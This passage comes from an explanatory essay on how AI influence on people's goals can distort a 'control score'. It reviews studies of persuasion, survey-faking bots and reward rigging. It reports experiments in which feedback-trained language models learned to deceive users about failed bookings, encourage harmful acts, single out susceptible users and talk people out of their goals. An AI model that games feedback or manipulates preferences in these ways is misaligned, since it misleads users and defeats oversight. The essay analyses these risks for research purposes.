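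*Who's in Charge?* (2026) estimates how often conversations go badly in ordinary use, which experiments like these don't show. It analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from a single week in December 2025. At its rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, or roughly one in 1,300. About 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user. Software development made up about 40% of use and carried minimal risk, so the rate is higher in other conversations. These rates are per conversation, not per person, and someone who has ten conversations a day has 3,650 in a year. But "potential" means only that a conversation could have this effect, and the analysis found lower rates of actual disempowerment. The figures indicate where to look for changed goals, but a week of conversations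 can't show what users wanted before they started using Claude or what they want a year later.

### Companions

People talk to companion chatbots regularly and about themselves, so these chatbots are an obvious place to check whether AI systems change what people want from life. Two randomised trials, each lasting a month, have studied this kind of use.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), by Kirk and colleagues, describes a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship by adding a pattern, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity in larger or smaller amounts. Each participant got one setting for the whole trial. The researchers also randomised whether the conversations were about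 emotional or political topics and whether the chatbot remembered earlier ones. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that the settings worked as a graded dose without making the model less coherent. As the title indicates, the effects depended on the dose and on repeated exposure, and one-off experiments can't detect the effect of repeated exposure.

In the other trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They divided participants into nine groups, each with one of three forms of the chatbot and one of three tasks, and collected more than 300,000 messages. The main outcomes were four standard psychosocial measures, including problematic use of chatbots. Problematic use is at best indirect evidence about goals, because a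 person may spend every evening with a chatbot and wish she didn't. Inferring her goals from her behaviour would then give too much weight to a goal she would rank low.

Everyone in both trials talked to a chatbot, so the comparisons can show the effect of a warmer chatbot or a different task, but not how people would have changed over a month without a chatbot. That missing group matters most for the control score, because the comparison prior is the prior people would have without the AI influence.

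### When only the records change

An online survey can misreport goals if some respondents aren't people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that takes surveys on its own. It adopts an invented person's age, income and education, keeps its answers consistent, and types at human speed with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the attention checks that survey researchers use to screen respondents. When Westwood told the program never to answer in a way that was negative towards China, the share of its invented Americans who named China as their country's main military rival fell from 86% to 12%. He also found that adding between 10 and 52 partisan answers from the program would have put the other candidate ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign,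 which had 1,599 respondents on average.

A control score is harder to falsify than a close election poll. Suppose the town's residents have kept their old goals, so that an honest survey after the handover would give 0.42. Now let a share ε of the answers come from programs that all choose entertainment. The score becomes

M = (1 − ε) × 0.42 + ε × 0.9 = 0.42 + 0.48ε.

The score returns to 0.60 when 37.5% of the answers are false (ε = 0.375), or 600 false answers for every 1,000 real ones. If 1% of the answers are false, the score rises by only 0.005.

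The size of the problem depends on how common such answers are. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a preprint whose researchers checked about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies and flagged fewer than 1% as probably not written by a human. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, they flagged about 16% of 400 responses. A share of 16% would raise the town's score from 0.42 to about 0.50, which is far too little to hide the loss. Modern AI may account for less than that 16%, because the flagged answers were so poor that the lead researcher, Andrew Gordon, attributes them to older scripted bots.

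Gordon works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants. Prolific funded the study and built the detector, which correctly classified all 249 surveys in a test. Westwood declined an invitation to take part and objects that outsiders can't examine the detector. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), including Gordon, object that Westwood has withheld his code and argue that completing one survey is much easier than maintaining a false identity on a panel that tracks its members over time. Two of them have worked for or advised Prolific, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Their point about panels still seems correct. Westwood showed that AI systems can fake survey answers convincingly, but the existing counts don't suggest that this happens often enough on well-run panels to change a control score much. However, a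 count made with one company's private detector isn't strong evidence. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, many apparent bots have turned out to be people abroad who fill in surveys for money.

Real respondents who get help from AI may be the bigger problem. Westwood cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34.3% said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use at close to a third in text-heavy paid online tasks, and warns that AI help can shape the response itself as well as its wording. A resident who asks a chatbot to tidy up a sentence about wanting more say in housing policy is still reporting her own goal, but if she asks it what residents of her town should care about and pastes in the answer, the goal comes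 from the model. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, connect AI-assisted answers with homogenization, which would matter for a goal prior because many people who consult the same few models could end up naming the same few goals.

Suppose that 34.3% of respondents in the town consult a chatbot and all of them then name entertainment. If they would otherwise have answered like everyone else, the weight on entertainment rises from 0.20 to 0.47 and the score from 0.42 to 0.58. No real chatbot would be so uniform, but the example shows how large the error can be even if every respondent is real. The risk is greatest in surveys that let people describe what they want in their own words, which are otherwise the best surveys for compiling a list of goals. Few people would bother to ask for help if they only had to tick one of three boxes.

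Choices leave records too, and AI systems influence many of those choices before an analyst sees the records. When Gauthier and colleagues recruited participants, 76% were using X's algorithmic feed, which was the default. Many may have liked it, but some had probably never looked for the other setting, and the record is the same for both. Records of follows on X have a similar defect. Among participants who started on the chronological feed, 8.0% of those who stayed on it followed a conservative account at the end of the trial, compared with 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed. An analyst who later collected lists of followed accounts would treat every follow as a sign of what the user wanted, including those that began as recommendations.

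An AI agent that acts on a person's behalf would weaken the link further. Suppose a resident asks an agent to make her evenings less dull and to do something about the broken streetlights. The agent books ten films, sends one complaint to the council, gets no reply and stops. A prior based on the agent's log would give films ten times the weight of streetlights, although she may care more about the streetlights. An agent that moves on when it gets stuck leaves more entries for easy goals than for hard ones, so weights from such logs would tend to favour goals with high attainment and inflate the control score. This is only an argument from how logs are produced. Researchers could test it by asking people to rank their own goals and comparing the rankings with their agents' logs.

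### From shifted opinions to a goal prior

The experiments show that AI systems can change what people report, and sometimes what they do, under realistic conditions. They are much weaker evidence that AI systems have already changed the weights in a prior over life goals. Those weights are relative, so they change only when some goals gain at the expense of others. A chatbot that made someone keener on every goal by the same proportion would leave the weights unchanged. Most of the experiments measure how far people agree with one statement at a time, which doesn't show whether some goals have gained at the expense of others.

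The priority rankings in Gauthier and colleagues' study come closest to showing that an AI system changed people's goals. They record a trade-off between aims, and the study tested a large platform's actual algorithm over seven weeks, which is long for this literature. But the rankings concern public policy, and a person can rank crime above climate change as a national issue while caring most about her children and her job. The experiments on sycophancy deal with aims in people's own lives but cover a single conversation. The donation experiment involved a real trade-off, but only £1 was at stake.

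Party identification didn't change in the trial on X. In a statement from the University of St.Gallen, the researchers suggest that opinions on current issmay shift quickly, while political identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks allows. The result therefore doesn't establish that deeper commitments, including life goals, are safe from influence. Both slow change and no change are plausible, because people do change what they want over decades but also resist most attempts to persuade them.

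Randomising individuals may also miss the largest effects. A control group that doesn't use chatbots still watches films, reads news and talks to friends, and AI systems influence all of these. If AI shifts the whole culture, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, both groups shift with it and the difference between them can be zero.

The experiments also do not settle whether the bias would raise the control score, which would happen only if people shifted weight towards goals that are easy to attain. The algorithm on X moved priorities towards inflation, immigration and crime, and there is no obvious reason to think ordinary users can do more about those than about other national problems. A persuasive chatbot moves opinion in whatever direction its operator wants, which need not be towards easier goals. The case for an upward bias is stronger for companions and entertainment systems, because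 they may draw people towards wants that the system itself can satisfy, but this is a conjecture until someone measures weights and attainments in the same people.

In a direct test, researchers would ask participants to divide 100 points among a fixed list of goals, worded as ends rather than policies. They would randomly assign some participants to use the AI system for a year or more and others to go without it. They would repeat the questions during the trial and again some months after it ended, in person for at least part of the sample so that those participants could not answer with AI help. They would also estimate attainment of each goal without relying on participants' own optimism. Finally, they would compare stated priorities with logs of the same people's clicks, purchases and agents' actions, to distinguish changes in people's goals from changes in the records of them.

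The test would have to be large. Suppose each participant names one most important goal, and 20% of the group without the AI system choose entertainment. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25% at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group. They would need about 6,500 in each to detect a rise to 22%. Even the smaller rise would add 0.012 to the score in the town after the handover, and if it recurred every year, it would hide the whole loss in 15 years. To measure influence that spreads through a shared culture, researchers would have to randomise whole towns or schools. This would take many more participants, because people in the same town tend to change together.

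## What happens when a system is rewarded for the score

So far, nobody in the town has had anything to gain from the control score. The analyst calculates it and the council reads it. If an AI system shifts residents' goals, the shift is a side effect of something else, such as keeping people entertained, and can raise or lower the score. Now suppose the council pays the company behind the AI systems a bonus that grows with the score. The company then earns money from any shift of goals towards what is easy to attain.

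Nobody at the company has to plan this. It might try several versions of the entertainment system in different neighbourhoods and keep whichever gives the highest score. A version that happens to make residents care less about how the town is run will have an advantage. Reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system by strengthening whatever behaviour earned reward, selects in the same way automatically. The score could even be the AI system's own objective. Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to maximise a measure of human power. If that measure used a changing prior over goals, as they suggest, a system's influence on people would alter the measure it maximises.

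Just after the handover, before residents' goals have changed, attainment in the town is 0.9 for entertainment (B) and 0.3 for the two civic goals (A and C), and the score is 0.42. The company could raise the score to 0.50 either with the complaints office, which raises attainment of A and C to 0.4, or by persuading about 133 residents in 1,000 to switch to entertainment. It would presumably choose whichever is cheaper. Once goals start to shift, the office also becomes a worse investment, because fewer residents hold the goals it serves.

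### A model with changeable preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formally model such situations in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the AI system's action helps determine the next state of the world, and a fixed reward function rates each step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her ratings. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change the cognitive state as well as the world.

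The same event can therefore have several ratings, and the designer has to decide which count. One option, real-time reward, rates each step by the reward function the person has at that step and adds up the results. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems do this implicitly when developers train them to maximise total clicks, because each click reflects the user's cognitive state at the time. A yearly bonus based on the control score works the same way, because each year's score uses the goals residents have that year.

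In their main example, an AI system can either leave a man called Bob alone or expose him to conspiracy theories. Exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and leaving him alone returns him to his original state. His ratings are as follows:

| | Left alone | Exposed to conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | 10 | −100 |
| Bob's preferences as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

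The first exposure gives a reward of −100, because Bob still has his original preferences, and every later one gives 100. Leaving him alone gives 10 each time. Over two steps, the total reward is 0 for constant exposure and 20 for leaving him alone. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten they are 800 and 100. A system that maximises real-time reward over three or more steps will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one, even though he originally wanted never to see conspiracy material, whether or not he later came to believe it.

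The −100 might understate how much the original Bob minds. If he had answered −10,000, influencing him would take a long time to produce a net gain in reward. Carroll and colleagues reply that the later Bob could then inflate his ratings too, and the contest would never end. The control score rules out such a contest because attainment can't exceed 1. But the score records only which goals residents hold and how attainable those goals are, so those who would hate to lose interest in public life have no way to make that count.

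The numbers alone don't show that the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for a story about an AI trainer that nudges a tired woman to exercise. She resents the nudges at first but welcomes them once she has more energy. Many people would approve of the trainer and disapprove of the conspiracy feed, so their judgement must depend on something outside the model. The other objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare all have faults too. They rate everything by the person's initial preferences, by those she would have had without the system, or by one privileged set, or they require an outcome to be acceptable under every set.

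### How far ahead the system looks

The horizon is the number of steps over which a system adds up its reward. Suppose the company spends a year's service budget on promoting entertainment. During that year, the attainment of A and C drops to 0.1 and the score drops to 0.26, which is 0.16 lower than without the promotion. Afterwards the budget goes back to services, A and C return to 0.3, and 300 more residents in 1,000 now want entertainment most. The score is then 0.60, which is 0.18 higher each year than without the promotion. The plan therefore raises the company's total score only if its contract lasts two years or more.

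Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Their theorem assumes a world with finitely many states and no chance events, where the person can have only two sets of preferences. She starts with one, and a particular action, in a state the system can reach, switches her permanently to the other. If the system can then earn a higher long-run average reward per step than it ever could without influencing her, every optimal policy influences her when the horizon is long enough. Any reward lost at first is limited, while the total gain keeps growing with each step. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, who reverts whenever the system leaves him alone, but the same reasoning applies to him.

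Changing how far ahead a system plans can remove one kind of influence and introduce another. With a horizon of two steps, the system would not influence Bob. But in another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a short horizon causes the problem. A recommender can offer a user ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait brings more reward at first but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, so later ratings fall. A system with a horizon of one step chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead avoids it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. However, a longer horizon might also allow a recommender to increase its reward by making users addicted, which takes time.

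In the town, a one-year contract would rule out the plan that takes a year to show results, but not a publicity campaign just before the annual survey. The shifts in opinion that chatbots produce mostly fade within months, so they are a poor way to change what people want from life. But they would last long enough to earn a bonus if the survey came a week later.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted. Carroll and colleagues describe recommenders that choose one video at a time but aim to maximise the length of the whole viewing session. If developers repeatedly deploy and retrain such a system, it should eventually behave as though it planned ahead, because session length also depends on later recommendations. A control score likewise depends on what the system does later if attainment refers to goals that take years to reach.

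### Steering the estimate of people's goals

A company can also raise its bonus by influencing how the analyst estimates the weights. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn what to aim for while they are already acting. They define a learning process as a rule that takes everything that has happened and returns probabilities for the possible reward functions. They want such a process to have two properties:

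- It is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent's actions don't change. The agent can affect how much it learns about those facts, but not what they are.
- It is unriggable if the reward function that the agent should expect to learn, averaged over the possible outcomes, is the same whatever the agent does.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker, which earns a reward of 10, or a doctor, which earns 1. The child treats the answer as final. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable because it doesn't matter which parent the child asks. If the mother is sure to answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can rig the result by choosing the parent. If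 each parent's answer is like a separate coin toss, the process is unriggable because the chances are the same with either parent, but it is influenceable because the child chooses whose answer counts.

Suppose the town's analyst re-estimates the weights each year and the company can choose between two survey panels. In the panel recruited by phone, 20% of people want entertainment most, compared with 50% in the panel recruited through the entertainment app. Choosing the app panel raises the score from 0.42 to 0.60, although no resident's goals or abilities have changed. Paying for a larger random sample passes the test because it makes the estimate more precise without changing its expected value, but persuading residents before the survey does not pass.

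In general, the expected score is

E[M] = Σ ( E[P(g)] × E[V(g)] + Cov(P(g), V(g)) ),

where Cov, the covariance, is positive if the weight of a goal tends to be high when its attainment is high. The system can predictably raise its score through the estimate if it can move the expected weights towards goals with higher attainment. An unriggable process rules this out, but the covariance leaves another way. Suppose a lottery will decide whether A or B gets an upgrade that raises its attainment to 0.9, while the other goal has 0.3. Before the draw, the company must commit itself to publicising either the winning goal or the losing one, and the publicised goal will get a weight of 0.7. Both goals have an expected weight of 0.5 in either case. But the score will be 0.72 if the company publicises the winner and 0.48 if it publicises the loser.

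A positive covariance can also be a good sign, such as when a council finds out what residents want and then improves those services. In that case attainment changes in response to the weights, which is the reverse of what happens in the lottery. An analyst who has only the final figures can't tell the two cases apart, and would need to know what changed first and why.

With a riggable process, a system can gain from making things worse by every standard under consideration. Armstrong and colleagues change the child's problem so that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her and gets 10 − 1 = 9, because asking the father would give only 1. Carroll and colleagues construct a similar case for real-time reward. A person with the original preferences rates being left alone 5 and being influenced 0, while the new preferences give ratings of 25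 and 20. Both sets of preferences favour being left alone, but a system with a long horizon will keep influencing the person, because 20 per step is better than 5. Suppose the company in the town lowers every attainment by 0.05 to fund a campaign that moves 300 residents in 1,000 to entertainment. The score rises from 0.42 to 0.55, although under any fixed weights it would have fallen by 0.05.

A riggable process can also reward an agent for avoiding information. Armstrong and colleagues simulated the career example on a small grid, with money above the agent, a stethoscope below it and a parent on either side. In one version, both parents would answer "doctor". The agent's estimate stayed at even odds until it asked, so it learned to go straight for the money without asking, which earned a nominal reward of 4.9. By the standard the parents would have set, it earned −0.1, while an agent that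 followed their answer earned 0.9. A company that decides when the town holds its next survey has the same incentive. If the last survey gave a score of 0.72 and residents have since regained their old goals, a new survey would lower the score to 0.42, so the company benefits from postponing it.

Whether a process is riggable can depend on a small difference in the instructions. Armstrong and colleagues compare telling an agent to maximise the reward written in an envelope an hour ago with telling it to maximise the reward that someone will write there in an hour. The agent can't change the old message, but it can write the new one itself. A third instruction refers to what the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on, which the agent can't influence either. For the control score, the old message corresponds to a baseline prior, the future message to the current prior,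 and the hypothetical message to a comparison prior. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. This is a problem for the town, because it repeats the survey to let residents change the weights.

### Experiments with user feedback

These arguments show which strategy would maximise a reward, but training doesn't always find it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether language models learn to influence the people who rate them. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. In each round, the researchers trained the model towards the highest-rated conversations and away from the lowest-rated ones. They used four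 kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings across them.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-style conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted encouragement. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. In political conversations, it agreed with even extreme views. When a booking tool failed, it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, since they couldn't see the error.

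Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, so that the rest rewarded good advice. The model learned to recognise the susceptible users from their background information and to behave badly only with them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between it and the original model. A system rewarded for a control score has less to gain from so few people, because moving 2% of the town's residents to entertainment adds only 0.012 to the score. But the experiment suggests that a model can learn a strategy in training even when it works on very few people.

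The result closest to the town came when Williams and colleagues tried to fix the problem by using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking conversations, this stopped the model from lying about the failed booking, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In terms of the control score, the model couldn't help users achieve their goal, so it reduced their interest in it. Filtering worked better in some of the other settings. Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect, even when they made up to 75% of it.

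Williams and colleagues used simulated users and designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. They acknowledge that the setting in which users consider harmful actions is unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what training can do with exploitable ratings, not how common such ratings are. Real users do seem to give some exploitable ratings, since people in the trials of sycophantic chatbots gave higher ratings to the chatbot that took their side. The conversations were also very short. Williams and colleagues tried optimising over as many as ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with one or two steps. The theorem about long horizons therefore remains untested, although the results do show that a system can still learn to influence users when trained over a short horizon.

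Most of what the model learned also resembles falsifying a record more than changing a person's goals. Williams and colleagues call it "feedback gaming" for this reason, and reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes, such as changes in values. A user who gives a thumbs up after being falsely told that her flight is booked still wants the flight, but her rating is wrong because she doesn't know what happened.

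Later work has extended parts of this research. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) examines language models that compete for audiences, a situation closer to that of a company with rivals, and discusses simulated users as a promising basis for training. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) studies models' conversations with real people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India about public policy, finance and health. Some of the participants' decisions have real stakes. The study measures how often a model uses manipulative methods separately from whether participants' beliefs and behaviour change. Measuring the two separately would help in auditing the town's company, because a manipulative campaign might fail while an honest one might shift many people's goals. But the experiments evaluate existing models and don't test what a model learns when its reward depends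 on participants' responses.

None of these experiments used a control score as the reward. Researchers could start with a simulated town, train one system on a score with fixed weights and another on a score with weights from repeated surveys, and then compare attainment. The source of the weights would probably matter a lot. If the company compares two versions of its system using surveys of 1,000 residents each, the sampling error in the difference between the scores is about 0.011, so a version that moves 2% of residents to entertainment would be hard to distinguish from chance. Clicks and conversation logs supply far more data and do so continuously, like the ratings in Williams and colleagues' experiments. A system trained on weights from those sources would have many more opportunities to learn which kinds of influence raise its score.

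## Which changes of goals should count against control

Isaiah Berlin encountered the town's problem when he defined political freedom, in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, as the absence of obstacles to what a person desires. He later withdrew this definition, pointing out in a correction quoted by Mises Daily that if freedom depended on satisfying desires, he could make people freer by conditioning them to want less. Similarly, a company that conditioned every resident of the town to want only entertainment would raise the control score to 0.9, its maximum after the handover, but a resident who did try to influence the council would still succeed only three times in ten.

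Berlin's remedy was to count the options open to a person whether or not she wants them, as attainment already does. But in a footnote to the lecture, he suggests that a person's freedom depends on how many possibilities she has, how easy each one is, and how important each is in her plan of life, given her character. Ease corresponds to V, and importance is close to P. Someone who can condition a person's character can also change what is important to her, so Berlin's objection partly applies to his own measure.

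### Giving up on what one cannot get

In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fox to question whether satisfying wants should be the standard of justice. A utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since he no longer wants them. Elster calls this change adaptive preference formation, in which wants adjust to what is possible through a process the person neither chooses nor notices. If people could adapt to anything, every policy would eventually satisfy them, and their satisfaction would be useless for choosing between policies.

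Elster contrasts this with deliberate character planning. A Stoic who trains herself to want only what she can have may end up with the same wants as the fox, but she changed them on purpose. He suggests some ways to tell the two apart. People who adapt without noticing tend to belittle what they can't have, while people who plan their character tend to look for more to like in what they can have. Adapted wants also tend to change back when the lost option returns, whereas someone who has tried both options and learned which she prefers doesn't change back so easily.

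The town's survey can't show whether residents have come to think less of civic goals or more of entertainment, because the weights sum to 1 and either change produces the same figures. To tell the two apart, the analyst would have to ask residents to rate each goal separately. She could also test for reversal by giving some randomly chosen residents seats on a panel whose decisions bind the council, and checking whether they regain interest in how the town runs its services. If they did, that would be good evidence of sour grapes. If they didn't, they might have learned that they prefer entertainment, or just lost the habit of following local affairs.

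Powerful people can win open disputes, or keep awkward issues off the agenda so that no dispute arises. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes argues that they can also shape what others want, so that no grievance forms. Someone who looks for conflict as a sign of power will then find none, and may mistake the lack of conflict for consent.

Both accounts could apply in the town. A resident who loses interest in the council after it ignores two of her letters resembles the fox, while one whose entertainment system gradually keeps her away from meetings is closer to Lukes's case. The fall in attainment causes the shift in weights in the first case, but in the second the shift could happen even if attainment never fell. Lukes's account, however, has to distinguish people's real interests from their wants, and critics have long asked who is entitled to decide what those interests are.

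### No goals without influences

A serious objection is that people have no original goals for an AI system to distort. In *Endogenous Preferences* (1998), the economist Samuel Bowles argues that markets and other economic institutions affect people's values, tastes and personalities as well as distributing goods. They do so by framing situations, rewarding some traits over others, and influencing how the young learn from their elders.

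The political theorist Lisa Disch similarly argues that when politicians claim to speak for a group, they help to create the group and its sense of what it wants, rather than simply conveying existing interests. Commuters, for example, may not think of themselves as having a common interest until a candidate campaigns about the trains.

Even asking people what they want can affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people form preferences partly in response to the question. People favour a medical treatment more when researchers describe its results in terms of survival rather than mortality, even when the odds are identical. Their preferences can also depend on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate each option or put a price on it. Kanwal and Tran conclude that eliciting a preference is itself an intervention in how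 it forms.

If so, the town's first survey has no special authority. Its weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 reflect schools that taught civic duty, a newspaper that covered the council, parties that needed volunteers, and an analyst who offered exactly three answers. The old council may have benefited from residents' sense of duty as much as the company now benefits from their indifference. Calling the later goals distorted would just favor the older influences, which may have been worse. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes people's preferences about work, care and obedience. A woman who grew up believing that politics was for men would have given goal A no weight in the first survey, and an analyst who protected her goals from change would be protecting the effects of that upbringing.

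In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), Nora Ammann accepts that values are malleable and sees two risks in this. AI systems might change people's values illegitimately, or they might prevent legitimate changes. A measure that counted every change from people's answers to the first survey as a loss of control would encourage AI systems to prevent legitimate changes.

The objection refutes the claim that the first survey recorded residents' true goals, but it doesn't show that all influences are equally good or bad. All beliefs have causes too, yet few people would trust a belief produced by hypnosis as much as one based on a laboratory test. Kanwal and Tran go about as far as anyone in treating preferences as constructed, but they still want preferences to develop in ways that are coherent, well informed, protected from manipulation and acceptable to the person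 on reflection. Disch also thinks some kinds of representation are more democratic than others, depending on how much they encourage the people represented to object.

Measuring an influence requires two situations that differ in that influence, but the person can be subject to other influences in both. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper on changeable preferences defines influence by comparing how a person's preferences develop with the AI system and how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. In the second situation, parents, friends and television would still influence the person.

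Lukes relies on a comparison of this kind, Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana that had similar air pollution. East Chicago acted against it in 1949, but Gary, where a single company dominated, waited until 1962. People in both towns had been subject to many influences, but the comparison still provides some evidence of what one dominant company can do.

These comparisons depend on which alternative someone chooses. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists several for a recommender system: random recommendations, a chronological feed, a competitor's product, or no platform at all. The town's analyst could likewise compare the entertainment system with a less personalised version or with the old cinema, and would probably get different results. A comparison also measures only how far the system changed people's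 goals. It doesn't determine whether the change was objectionable, since their goals might have ended up worse without the system.

### Four tests

We can't settle that question from the town's figures either. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper gives an argument for this, using its matching stories of the conspiracy feed and the exercise trainer. Suppose chance decides which of the two stories an AI system is in. A rule based only on the ratings and how actions change them must give the same recommendation in both. If the system should influence the tired woman but not Bob, the rule will be wrong about one of them.

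The model may be incomplete because it omits whatever makes the two cases different, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that researchers could elicit all the relevant facts in practice. The town's score can miss such a difference too. In another town with identical surveys and attainments, residents might have sat on committees for years only because nobody else would, and been delighted to stop. That town's score would also rise from 0.60 to 0.72.

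An analyst therefore needs evidence from outside the table. Four kinds come up repeatedly in this literature: whether the influence was open and possible to resist, whether people endorse the change once they know its cause, whether the influencer gained from it, and whether people lost something valuable on independent grounds. These overlap with incentives, intent, covertness and harm, the four features that Carroll and Chan's 2023 paper uses to characterise manipulation.

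#### Openness and resistance

Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. If she is aware of the attempt and meaningfully agrees to it, they call it persuasion. If she is aware but doesn't agree, they call it coercion. Manipulation seems to require her to be at least partly unaware.

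Ammann puts more weight on whether people direct the change themselves and can stop or redirect it. She imagines three people who come to love jazz. The first suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening carefully. The second joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to instil a love of jazz. The third watches jazz videos because a recommender keeps suggesting them. Most people would accept the first change and object to the second, but Ammann finds the third ambiguous.

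The shift towards goal B looks most like the third case. Residents know they have an entertainment system, and they can turn it off. But they may not know that the company tried several versions and kept the one that scored best, or that this version left people less interested in the council. If they haven't noticed this effect, they can hardly resist it. On these facts the shift partly fails the test, and it fails more clearly if the company knew about the effect and didn't tell them.

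It would be hard to measure how many residents were unaware. Carroll and colleagues warn that people may agree that a system changed them just because a researcher suggests it, and that even the system's designers may not understand what it does. An experiment would be more reliable. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them, and studies whether an interface that discloses the objective can intervene in the resulting change of beliefs. The analyst could adapt this by telling a random half of the residents what the company rewards the system for. If their interest in civic goals recovered, the shift had probably depended on concealment.

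But the company could easily fake disclosure by describing everything in terms of service that nobody reads. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts that more covertness will usually mean more manipulation, but warns that relying on covertness sometimes backfires. The test is also of little use in the fox's case, since no one concealed anything from him.

#### Endorsement

The analyst could explain the cause to the residents who moved to goal B and ask whether they are glad they changed, which at least leaves the judgement to them. Carroll and colleagues' 2023 paper similarly suggests asking social media users how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month, and asking them afterwards whether they approve of how it changed them.

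But the system may also have changed the standards by which people judge. Carroll and colleagues (2024) find that an AI system that aims for approval at the end has even more reason to influence people than one that aims for approval along the way, because it can ignore their earlier objections completely. Bob the conspiracy theorist approves of the feed that converted him. In the town, the residents whom the system has changed most may be the most likely to say they are happy about it.

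Asking people in advance has the opposite problem, because they may endorse a change that they later regret. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI assistant could motivate him to pursue this ambition, but he would hate the life once he became a poet.

A cautious analyst might accept a change only if people approve of it both before and after. Carroll and colleagues analyse a similar rule, which permits influence only if the result is at least as good as having no system, according to every set of preferences. The rule protects Bob, but it also forbids the exercise trainer. It would probably rule out the town's entertainment system, because most residents began with civic goals and became less likely to achieve them as their goals shifted. Ideal-adviser theories instead consider what a fully informed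 version of the person would want, which is harder to find out.

#### Gain to the influencer

A company whose bonus depends on the control score gains when residents move to goal B, so the shift fails this test. Without the bonus, whether the shift fails depends on how else the company earns money from entertainment.

Carroll and colleagues take a more exact definition from work on causal diagrams, in which a system has an incentive to control something if its actions can affect its reward by changing that thing. The bonus gives the system an incentive to control residents' goals, although training may not have led it to act on that incentive. The council could test this by calculating the bonus with the old weights in half the neighbourhoods. If the system then stopped drawing residents there away from civic goals, it had probably been responding to the incentive.

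A lot of acceptable influence also fails this test. A teacher's job is to change what pupils believe and care about. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an AI system that chooses the order of mathematics exercises. The system has an incentive to change students' beliefs, and it would be useless without that incentive.

Harmful changes can also occur without anyone planning them or gaining from them, as in the gradual losses that Kulveit and colleagues fear. A measure that counted only changes someone planned or gained from would miss much of what it was built to detect. Evidence that someone gained from a change is better used as a reason to investigate than as proof that the change should count against control.

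#### Independent value

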